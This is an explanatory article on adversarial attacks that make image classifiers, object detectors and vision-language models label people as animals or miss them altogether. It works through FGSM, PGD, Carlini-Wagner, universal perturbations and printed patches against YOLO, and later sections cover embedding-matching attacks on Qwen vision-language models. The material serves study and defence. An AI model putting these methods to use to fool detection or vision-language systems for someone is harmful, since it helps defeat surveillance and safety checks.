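# Adversarial attacks that make image recognition systems label people as animals

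## What does it mean for a vision system to label a person as an animal?

An adversarial attack on an image recognition system is a deliberate change to an image, or to something in front of the camera, that makes the system give a wrong answer. Some of these attacks make the system label a person as an animal, for example a pedestrian as a dog, zebra or giraffe. Research on adversarial attacks grew rapidly from 2013, when, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern image recognition.

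In a typical case, someone walks past a camera in a brightly patterned sweater, and the software draws a rectangle on the video frame and labels it "giraffe". Didero and Conti (2022), in *CAPABLE*, reported such results for knitwear that became the fashion label Cap_able. They filmed people wearing the garments and ran YOLO, a widely used family of detection models, on the footage. Depending on the pattern, YOLO detected people, animals such as dogs, zebras and giraffes, or nothing.

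When a detector outputs "giraffe" for an image of someone in patterned clothing, it may have drawn the box around the whole wearer, with "giraffe" in place of "person", or only around a patch of cloth. In the second case, it may also draw a box labelled "person" around the wearer, which means the clothing hasn't hidden them. Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing* reports Cap_able's statement that YOLO misses the wearer and finds the animals "within the fabric". If the fabric carries a recognisable picture of a giraffe, labelling that picture "giraffe" is barely an error, and the error that matters is the failure to detect the person.

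### Four kinds of system

News coverage tends to use "facial recognition" for at least four kinds of software that produce different outputs.

A classifier scores a whole image against a fixed list of labels and outputs the label with the highest score. The ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2010 and set the standard for this task, allowed one true label per picture out of 1,000, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). This type of classifier does not locate objects, and it gives a single answer even if a photograph shows a man, a bicycle and a dog.

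An object detector takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a label. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how one detector, YOLOv2, does this. The network reduces the image to a coarse grid and proposes five boxes for each grid cell. Each proposed box has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (an estimate of whether the box contains any object) and a score for every possible label. Most of the proposals are useless, and the software discards them.

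A face recognition system finds a face in the picture, converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the face), and compares that embedding with those of known people. The result is either a match or no match, so the system cannot output a label such as "giraffe".

A vision-language model takes an image together with text, such as a question, and answers in words. It can answer "a man in a sweater with a giraffe print", which a classifier or detector limited to a fixed list of object names cannot express.

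Fooling one of these systems leaves the others largely unaffected, because each has learned from different examples and often looks at different pixels. Didero and Conti argue that if a wearer's face falls outside YOLO's boxes, no system will compute the wearer's biometric data. That is true only if the face recognition software searches solely inside the detector's boxes. Software that finds faces itself doesn't need YOLO, and a sweater leaves the face uncovered. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that NtechLab, which sells face recognition, said its software had detected every face in Cap_able's demonstration video. NtechLab has a commercial interest in saying so, but the result is what one would expect from the design of these systems.

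Face recognition can also fail while person detection still works. A reviewer for Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* wore reflective glasses that made an iPhone's face recognition useless, but a security camera in the same test still sent its "human detected" alert. The test involved only one reviewer and one camera, so it provides little evidence of how often the glasses work.

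### From scores to labels

Inside a classifier, the last step before the answer is a list of raw scores, one per label. These are logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, and the usual way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. An invented model with only three labels gives an ordinary photograph of a woman a logit of 4 for "person", 2 for "zebra" and 1 for "giraffe". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probability of "person" is 54.6/64.7, or 84%. The table adds two altered versions of the same photograph.

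| Image | person | zebra | giraffe | Output at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.0 → 84% | 2.0 → 11% | 1.0 → 4% | person |
| Strong attack | 2.5 → 18% | 4.0 → 79% | 1.0 → 4% | zebra |
| Weak attack | 2.0 → 32% | 2.2 → 39% | 1.9 → 29% | nothing |

The percentages depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would leave the percentages unchanged. The "person" logit is 2 higher than the "zebra" logit. To get this woman labeled a zebra, an attacker has to raise "zebra", lower "person", or do both, by a total of slightly more than 2.

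The last column depends on a confidence threshold, below which the software doesn't report a label. Thys and colleagues used 0.4 for their detector. In the weak attack, "zebra" leads at 39%, so the software reports nothing at that threshold, but at 0.35 it would report a zebra. Whether an attack "made the system see an animal" can therefore depend on a setting the operator chose. The animal labels in Didero and Conti's tests ranged from 30% to 99% confidence, and a threshold of 0.4 would hide the weakest of them. Confidence reflects how far one score is above the rest, a gap that attacks manipulate, and a confidence of 99% does not mean a 99% chance of being right.

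In the detector YOLOv2, the final score for a box is its objectness score times the probability of the label. Suppose a box has a 79% probability of "zebra", as in the strong attack above. If its objectness is 0.9, the final score is 0.71 and the detector labels the person a zebra. If its objectness is 0.3, the final score is only 0.24 and the person goes undetected. Later versions of YOLO score each label separately instead of making the probabilities add up to 100%, so "person" and "zebra" can both score high for one box, and raising one doesn't necessarily lower the other.

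### The label list sets the possible errors

A model with a fixed list of labels can only mislabel a person as something on that list. For many detectors the list comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with every listed object outlined. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted categories that a four-year-old would recognise. They combined the categories of an older dataset with common words for visible objects and the names children aged four to eight gave to things around them. They then voted on the 272 candidates, tried to keep groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture balanced, and dropped categories for which they could not easily find 5,000 examples. The 80 categories they released from the remaining 91 excluded hats, shoes and eyeglasses.

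Current YOLO models still use the 80 COCO categories. The list in Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset* has "person" in first place and includes ten animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Zebras and giraffes keep appearing in stories about people and detectors mainly because they are two of those ten. A detector with this list cannot label anyone a pig or a monkey, whatever that person wears. Bold coats probably help as well, since stripes and patches are easy to print or knit, while a bear's plain brown fur has little pattern to copy.

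Thys and colleagues were trying to hide people from YOLOv2 with an adversarial patch, a printed square. In one variant, they optimized the patch to lower the "person" score. The pattern unintentionally came to resemble a teddy bear, which is on the COCO list of labels, and "teddy bear" outscored "person". They note that such a patch works less well against models whose training data lack that label.

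*Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 398 animals among ImageNet's 1,000 labels: 269 wild species, 127 domestic breeds and two extinct creatures, the trilobite and the triceratops. The full list, in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*, includes "zebra" but not "giraffe" or "person". Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* that only three labels describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

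The ImageNet challenge list has no "person" label because Russakovsky and colleagues required that no label on the list sit above another in ImageNet's tree of concepts. "Person" sits above "scuba diver", which is on the list. For the same reason, the list has no general "dog" label, although it includes well over a hundred breeds.

Yang and colleagues nonetheless found at least one face in 17% of the images, mostly under labels for other things. The figure was 59% in the clothing categories and under 2% in the bird categories. A standard ImageNet classifier that labels a portrait "suit" or "sunglasses" is therefore working as intended.

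The meaning of a claim that "a classifier mistook a person for a zebra" depends on the model's labels. A model that uses the standard ImageNet list has no "person" label, so the attack more likely changed its answer from something like "jersey" to "zebra". That list has no "giraffe" label either, so a model that labels a person as a giraffe must use a different list. Switching from "person" to "zebra" requires a model with both labels, such as one trained on COCO or on the full ImageNet collection, which according to Hugging Face has 2,832 categories of people.

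The list of labels also affects how surprising an animal label is. If errors were spread evenly across the ImageNet labels, about 40% would be animals. On COCO, the share would be 13%, or 10 of the 79 labels other than "person". Real errors are not spread evenly, because models confuse things that look alike, but an animal label from an ImageNet model is still weak evidence that anyone intended one.

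### Kinds of attack, and what counts as success

Attacks are usually classified by the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system outputs a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "zebra", while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Attacks on object detectors can also be hiding attacks, which make the detector report nothing where the person stands. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) contrasts these with "appearing" attacks, in which a patch resembles an object closely enough that the detector reports that object. A sweater that makes the detector draw a box labeled "giraffe" and none labeled "person" combines hiding and appearing attacks.

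Detectors are generally harder to fool than classifiers. According to NIST, this is because the attacker has to fool the model in many overlapping boxes of different sizes, while a classifier gives only one answer. An attack that has to work in front of a camera must also keep working when the distance, angle and light change.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. With white-box access, they have the model's internal parameters and can calculate which pixel changes will move which logit. With black-box access, they can at most submit images and look at the results. NIST further divides black-box attacks by what the system returns. Some systems return confidence scores, so an attacker can see that a change raised "zebra" from 11% to 15% and continue in that direction. Others return only the final label, which gives the attacker far less information, yet recent methods typically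 need fewer than 1,000 attempts to fool a classifier. Many cases fall between white-box and black-box access, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) uses a common approach for clothing, in which the attacker builds the patch with full access to one person detector and then tries it on detectors whose workings are unknown.

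Studies summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that met the goal, which means little unless the goal is stated. Suppose 100 people in patterned sweaters walk past a detector. It labels 40 of them "zebra", gives 25 another wrong label, detects nothing for 15 and labels 20 "person". The success rate is 40% if the goal was the label "zebra" (a targeted attack), 65% if any wrong label counts (an untargeted attack), 15% if the goal was to go undetected (a hiding attack), and 80% if any result other than "person" counts.

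In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, Cap_able's founder puts the garments' success rate against YOLO at around 60%. The article takes this to mean that the software identifies a giraffe, say, "but not a human face". YOLO's standard list of labels doesn't include faces, so the 60% may count people labeled as animals, people the software failed to detect, or both.

A success rate also needs to be compared with a control. In experiments by Thys and colleagues, the best patch cut the share of people the detector found to 26%, while a patch of random noise, applied in the same way, cut it to 87%. Some of the loss therefore came from putting any busy square in front of a body.

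Models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. When Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector over ImageNet, it falsely detected 20 faces in 50 photographs of Bernese mountain dogs. The opposite error, labeling a person as an animal, also occurs without an attack. An attack requires intent, but it need not be sophisticated. NIST describes a man in New Jersey who, according to prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driver's licences past an identity check. A zebra label looks the same whether it results from an attack or an ordinary error. Telling the two apart requires a second recording of the same person, in the same place and light, wearing a plain sweater.

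## How can a change too small to see turn "person" into "zebra"?

In a targeted attack on a classifier, the attacker looks for the small change to an image that does most to raise the score of one chosen label. A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and each number runs from 0 to 255. Software usually divides them all by 255, which gives values between 0 and 1. Call the photograph $x$, the change $\delta$ and the chosen label $t$, in this case "zebra". The attacker has to solve this problem:

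$$\min_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The loss $L$ is a number that falls as the model's score for label $t$ rises. Attackers often use cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. The model gave the unaltered photograph of the woman in the earlier table an 11% probability of "zebra", so the loss was 2.2. The strong attack raised that probability to 79%, which lowered the loss to 0.24.

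The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most that any single value may change. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Most people would miss a change like that in an ordinary photograph, although faint speckle may show in a smooth patch of sky. The budget is only a rough measure of how visible a change is. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no measure of the distance between two images matches human perception perfectly.

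### Thousands of tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are sensitive to such small changes because they behave too much like linear models, which are easy to fool when they have enough inputs. Researchers had at first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were sensitive because their behaviour was so irregular.

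A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Take an invented one with two labels, "person" and "zebra", that accepts photographs 224 pixels wide and 224 high. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. The label depends on the gap $g$, which is the "zebra" logit minus the "person" logit:

$$g(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$$

Where a weight $w_i$ is positive, a brighter value favours "zebra", and where it is negative, a brighter value favours "person". The attacker therefore raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε. All of these changes push the gap the same way, and together they add

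$$\sum_i w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Let $m$ be 0.001. Changing one value by 8/255 then moves the gap by about 0.00003, which is nothing. Changing all 150,528 values moves it by about 4.7.

Suppose a photograph of a man starts with a gap of −4, so the model gives "zebra" a probability of about 2%. The table shows the effect of different changes to the photograph.

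| Change to the photograph | Effect on the gap | New gap | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4.0 | 2% |
| Aligned with the weights, ε = 2/255 | +1.2 | −2.8 | 6% |
| Aligned with the weights, ε = 4/255 | +2.4 | −1.6 | 16% |
| Aligned with the weights, ε = 8/255 | +4.7 | +0.7 | 67% |
| Random signs, ε = 8/255 | about ±0.01 | −4.0 | 2% |

The last row is a control, in which the attacker tosses a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it by 8/255. About half the changes push the score towards "zebra" and half towards "person", so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of $n$ instead of with $n$. With weights of roughly equal size, it is about 0.01, nearly 400 times smaller than the aligned change. This is why ordinary camera noise doesn't make the system label pedestrians as zebras, even when it alters the pixels as much as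 an attack would.

The gain would be slightly smaller in a real photograph than in the toy example, because a pixel value already at 0 or 1 cannot be pushed outside that range.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A change aligned with the model's weights raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They needed ε = 0.25, a far larger budget than 8/255, but people can still read the digits. The images have only 784 inputs, so there are far fewer small changes to add up.

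### From one step to many

Image classifiers used in practice have many layers and are nonlinear, so the effect of one pixel on the "zebra" score depends on the other pixels. Close to any particular photograph, though, the model behaves roughly like a linear one, and the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_x L$, gives the slope for each input value. An attacker with white-box access can compute all 150,528 slopes in one calculation. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train the network, but they adjust its parameters rather than the pixels.

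The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the toy solution to these slopes. In its targeted form it is

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the loss for "zebra". The original version was untargeted. It moved every value in the direction that raised the loss for the correct label, and any other label counted as success. Goodfellow and colleagues used this version to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. They moved each value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

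Taking a single step is fast but often fails to produce a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner tested this method on 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, had labelled correctly. It produced some wrong label for every photograph, with an average change of 0.004, or about 1/255. When they picked a wrong label at random in advance, the method produced that label for only 2% of the photographs, even though they tried many values of ε. The slopes at the original photograph did not reliably predict how the classifier would respond further away from it.

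Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. With a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, for example, a red value of 100 can rise to at most 104. If the slope points towards a brighter value each time, the value reaches 104 after four steps, and the projection cancels a fifth step to 105. If the slope then reverses because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value to 103. The one-step method cannot make such corrections. In Carlini and Wagner's test, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method reached the randomly chosen label for 99% of the photographs, and the largest change averaged 0.01,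 or about 2.6/255.

A search that only takes steps that improve the attack could get stuck at a weak one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by attacking several small pictures of digits and everyday objects, each from 100,000 random starting points within the allowed amount of change. For each picture, the runs ended at very different altered images, but with almost the same loss. So an attacker doesn't need a lucky starting point, at least for images of this kind.

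Mądry and colleagues also found limits to the linear explanation. The larger the change, the less it resembled the initial gradient, and some successful changes pointed partly against it. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the chosen label's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its finished adversarial version. Both findings can hold if small changes add up in some directions much as they do in the toy model, but the attacker can't identify the best direction from the slopes at the starting point and has to find it step by step.

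Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Instead of fixing ε, they searched for the smallest change that produces the chosen label:

$$\min_\delta\ \lVert\delta\rVert+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the logit of label $i$, so $f$ measures how far the logit for "zebra" is below the highest other logit. In the woman's unaltered photograph, "zebra" was 2 below "person", so $f$ = 2. After the strong attack, "zebra" was 1.5 above every other label. If the attacker sets $\kappa$ to 0, $f$ stops falling once "zebra" equals the highest other logit, and the rest of the search can go toward making the change smaller. With $\kappa$ = 5, $f$ keeps falling until "zebra" is 5 above, which helps if the image has to fool other models too. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the label relative to keeping the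 change small. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest $c$ that still worked.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of $f$, and this one, which uses logits, did best. Probabilities are less useful when the target label is far behind. In a two-label model with a gap of −14, "zebra" has a probability of less than one in a million. Raising the gap to −13 increases that probability to about two in a million, so a loss based directly on the probability hardly changes, while the logit gap changes by a full point. Their method reached a randomly chosen label on Inception v3 for every photograph, and the largest change to any value in a photograph averaged 0.006, or 1.5/255.

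These three methods date from 2017 or earlier, and researchers still use them. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) ran all three in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked current vision-language models with 50 rounds of the fast gradient sign method.

### Why "zebra" is harder to reach than any wrong label

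An attacker who only wants to get rid of the label "person" also succeeds if the model labels the image "zebra". The smallest change that produces some wrong label is therefore never larger than the smallest change that produces "zebra", and it is usually smaller, because a classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong ones for each image. For Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's method needed an average change of 0.004 for any wrong label, 0.006 for a random one and 0.01 for the least likely one.

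The difference can be much greater when attackers have a fixed limit on the size of the change and a limited number of steps. Zini and colleagues randomly paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with other photographs and tried to make four vision-language models describe the first picture in each pair as if it were the second. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, this worked for 2% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model. When any description with a different meaning counted as a success, the rate was 93% to 99.8%. Random pairing produces hard targets, such as making a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. The untargeted rates are also high partly because vague or nonsensical descriptions count as successes.

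Some labels are easier targets than others, partly because they start closer. A photograph of a horse already gives "zebra" a fairly high score, since the two animals have the same shape, and the attacker has less of a gap to close than with a photograph of a man. Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested this on three ImageNet classifiers. For each correct label they used language models, and CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, to pick the labels closest to it and furthest from it in meaning. With CLIP's choices, the results were as follows:

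| Method | Closest label reached | Furthest label reached |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 12–27% | 0–1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99–100% | 99–100% |

Similarity mattered a great deal for the one-step attack but hardly at all for PGD. The low figures for the Carlini–Wagner method are odd, because the original version never failed on ImageNet. The most likely explanation is that Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran it with a weaker setting, such as fewer steps. If so, the difference between a person and a zebra mainly means that the attacker has to search more thoroughly.

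Recent vision-language models show a weaker version of the pattern. For all 12 models tested in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the image pairs in successful targeted attacks were more similar than those in failed ones. The differences were small, and the comparison cannot show that similarity caused the successes.

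When the attacker doesn't choose a target label, the wrong label tends to be related to the original one. Many of the adversarial images in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) ended up in categories similar in meaning to their original categories. On the standard ImageNet list, which has no "person" label, an untargeted attack on a portrait labelled "suit" would probably produce another garment more often than an animal. An attacker who wants "zebra" therefore normally has to choose it as the target.

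### One change for many photographs

In the linear toy model, the best change depends only on the weights, so the attacker can compute it once and add it to any photograph, raising the gap by 4.7 each time. The model then labels every photograph whose gap was above −4.7 as "zebra". A change that works on most images is called a universal perturbation.

It wasn't obvious that real networks would have universal perturbations too. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$, within a fixed budget, that alters the label $k$ of most images:

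$$P\big(k(x+v)\ne k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the share of images that the attacker is willing to miss. The search starts with $v$ = 0 and goes through a collection of photographs one at a time. If adding $v$ doesn't change a photograph's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra push that would change it and adds that push to $v$. If $v$ then exceeds the budget, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit. The algorithm repeats this process over the whole collection until $v$ changes enough of the labels.

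Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations from 10,000 photographs and tested them on 50,000 new ones. A single perturbation that changed no value by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale altered between 78% and 94% of the labels, depending on which of six ImageNet classifiers they attacked. A perturbation built from only 500 photographs, one for every two possible labels, still altered more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet. In a control on one network, they limited the overall size of the change instead of the largest single value. Random noise altered about 10% of the labels, and the universal perturbation altered 85%.

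Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why a single change can work on most photographs. Each photograph has a shortest route across the boundary to another label, and they found that these routes cluster in a small set of shared directions. A random change restricted to 100 of those directions altered 38% of labels, about four times as many as unrestricted noise. The network is far from linear, but these similarities between photographs make it behave partly like the toy model. One explanation for why networks share such directions is that they rely on "non-robust features", faint patterns that help predict labels but that people don't notice.

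These universal perturbations were not designed to produce any particular label, but they caused most photographs to be given one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels take up large regions of the space of possible images. If "zebra" were a dominant label for some network, even an untargeted universal perturbation would make the network label many photographs "zebra".

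An attacker can also choose the label. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) states the problem as minimising the average loss over many images:

$$\min_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x+v,\,t)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |v_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

To find one perturbation that works on many photographs, the attacker solves the problem from the start of this section for an average over photographs instead of a single photograph. The perturbation fails on some photographs, but the attacker can apply it to new ones without further computing. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built such perturbations for eight randomly chosen labels on each of three ImageNet classifiers. On average, a perturbation made the three classifiers give the chosen label to 71%, 70% and 58% of the images, respectively.

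Sun and colleagues then compared the activity inside a network for images with and without the perturbation. The patterns were similar in the early layers. In the deep layers, the perturbed images produced activity concentrated in a few units, much as the perturbation did by itself. The perturbation dominates in those layers, and the original photograph acts more like background noise. That would explain why it matters so little whether the photograph shows a man, a car or a loaf of bread, although Sun and colleagues didn't test photographs of people separately.

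### How small the budget can be in 2026

A decade ago, pixel changes of 1 or 2 steps out of 255 could already fool classifiers. Making a vision-language model describe something else is harder, because the model can answer many different questions about the same picture and the answers should all agree. Researchers have usually tested such attacks with pixel changes of up to 8/255 or 16/255. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) asked whether attacks at 4/255 and below had been unsuccessful because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak.

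Their main test used Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model. It divides an image into blocks and converts each block into embeddings, which the language part of the model reads along with the user's question. The attacker picks a second image that shows the desired content and alters the first until the embeddings match, block by block:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

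$N$ is the number of blocks, $f_i$ is the embedding of block $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Qwen3-VL produces four sets of embeddings for each image, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss over all four. They ran 500 steps for each of 469 pairs of everyday photographs.

The researchers counted a replacement as complete only if the model identified the new object as the main one and its output listed that object as present and the original as absent. They repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with a different image encoder.

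| ε | Qwen3-VL confirms the new object | Complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL confirms the new object | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35% | 9% | 39% | 7% |
| 4/255 | 81% | 38% | 80% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 64% | 96% | 66% |

At a budget of 4/255, no value changes by more than 1.6% of its full range. When Zhang and colleagues matched only three of the four sets of embeddings, complete replacement at the same budget rose from 38% to 50%. For comparison, they also used PGD to push the model's written answer directly towards the name of the new object. With this method, complete replacement levelled off at around 24%, however large the budget, mostly because the model's answers still named the original object as well.

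Attacks on video worked with even smaller changes than attacks on images. When each pixel value could move by only one step up or down (1/255), 36% of 128 video pairs showed complete replacement, compared with almost none of the images. Zhang and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by the number of frames. The videos came from a different dataset, which may account for part of it.

In many of the other cases, the model mixed the two pictures. At 4/255, it confirmed the new object but failed at least one of the other questions for 42% of the image pairs. Even complete replacements kept some of the original scenery. After an attack turned a dog into a cat, the model described a tabby lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph. If the original showed a man and the target was a zebra, a partly successful attack could make the model report both.

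These results support the view that weak attacks had made the models look robust. Zini and colleagues had reached only 9% on a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL with a budget three times as large, though they used different images and a different measure of success. But the low budgets depend on favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues had full access to the model and fed it the altered images without compression or resizing, either of which could disrupt such a small change. They used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to grade the answers and didn't check its grades against human judgement. On a third model, LLaVA-1.5, the search didn't settle on a solution within 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues also averaged their figures over 102 kinds of subject and gave no separate result for people, so the 38% doesn't measure how often the attack turns a person into an animal.

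## How do attacks on object detectors give a person an animal label?

An object detector labels a person as an animal when it keeps a box around the person after filtering and an animal label has the highest score in that box. If it also keeps a box labelled "person" in the same place, it reports both a person and an animal. To get only the animal label, the attacker has to change the labels in all the overlapping boxes around the person while keeping at least one box's score above the filtering threshold.

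### From image to labelled box

YOLO is a one-stage detector, so a single pass through the network produces all the boxes and their scores. YOLOv2 divides the image into cells of 32 × 32 pixels and predicts five boxes for each cell. A 416 × 416 pixel photograph therefore has 13 × 13 cells and gives 845 boxes.

The software then discards most of these boxes. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, describe how YOLOv3 does this. It drops every box whose best score (objectness times label probability) is below a threshold, then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster of heavily overlapping boxes and deletes the rest. Most detectors run non-maximum suppression separately for each label, so a "dog" box doesn't delete a "person" box in the same place.

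Faster R-CNN, an older but still common detector, works in two stages. First, a region proposal network marks regions, called proposals, that may contain an object of any kind, without labelling them. The rest of the network then labels each proposal that remains after some pruning and adjusts its box. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) explains that this design is hard to fool because several proposals of different sizes and shapes cover the same object, and an attack has to change the label in all of them. Suppose ten proposals cover a woman and an attack changes the label of nine to "horse". If the tenth still gives "person" a score of 0.7, the detector reports both a person and a horse.

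Pruning causes a mathematical problem too. The detector either keeps a region or deletes it, so there is no slope for the attacker to follow. Chen and colleagues ran the proposal network at each step, treated the $m$ surviving regions as fixed, and lowered the average loss over all of them:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r}L(x_r,\,t)$$

Here $x_r$ is the part of the image inside region $r$ and $t$ is the chosen label. After each change to the pixels, the detector proposes new regions and the calculation starts again.

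An attack can act at several points in this process, but only some of them help to produce an animal label.

| What the attack changes | Effect if it works | Can an animal label result? |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness (YOLO) | The box falls below the threshold | No, because every label in the box loses |
| Label scores | The box stays but its label changes | Yes |
| Region proposals (Faster R-CNN) | Fewer regions reach the labelling stage | Only in the regions that remain |
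| Box position | The box shifts or has the wrong shape | Not from this change alone |

The entry for objectness follows from the multiplication. If objectness is 0.3, the product can't exceed 0.3 for any class, so a threshold of 0.4 rules out both "zebra" and "person".

### Mislabelling with full control of the pixels

In digital images, attackers can choose between these outcomes fairly reliably. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, using a many-step attack like PGD with the detector's own training loss, which has separate parts for objectness, box position and label. To make objects vanish, they used only the objectness part. To mislabel objects, they targeted the same boxes with different labels. No pixel value changed by more than about 8/255.

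Chow and colleagues ran most of their tests on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labels, six of which are animals. They counted a mislabelling as successful only if the new box matched the old one and had the chosen label. When they chose the label the detector ranked second for each object, most objects received it. When they chose the least likely label, fewer than 80% received it, even though the attack could change every pixel and nearly all the objects lost their correct label. These rates cover all kinds of objects, and the researchers give no separate rate for people.

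Two of their example pictures show people. Faster R-CNN labelled one person "dog" and the real dog in the same photograph "cat". SSD300, a one-stage detector, labelled a cyclist "dog" and a bicycle "horse". In both cases the attack aimed for the runner-up label, so "dog" was the detector's second choice for each person. When the attack aimed for the least likely label, the detectors labelled the two people "aeroplane" and "bus". The pictures are illustrations, but they suggest that when a detector chooses from a short list of labels, "dog" may be an easy target for someone attacking a photograph of a person.

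Mean average precision, the usual accuracy measure for detectors, can't distinguish attacks that make objects vanish from attacks that change their labels. It combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. For one version of YOLOv3, it fell from 83% to 0.3% when objects vanished and to about 3% when their labels changed. The two attacks can be told apart by the number of boxes, which dropped sharply in the vanishing attack and hardly changed in the mislabelling attack.

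In *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) point out that whether a detector finds an object often depends on the other objects around it. They used information about which objects tend to appear together, where, and at what size to plan attacks that produce a chosen wrong label. On detectors they had no access to, this raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points over earlier methods. It should therefore be harder to make a detector label a person at a bus stop as a giraffe than as a dog.

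### Lowering "person" or hiding the person

An attacker who prints a patch controls only a small part of the image and must choose which score to attack. Thys and colleagues compared three options on YOLOv2, using a square patch designed to be printed about 40 cm wide: lowering the "person" probability, lowering objectness, and lowering the product of the two. They placed each patch digitally on test photographs of pedestrians and measured recall, the share of people the detector still found.

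| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 78% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39% |
| Lowers objectness | 26% |

The 100% is there by construction, since Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer.

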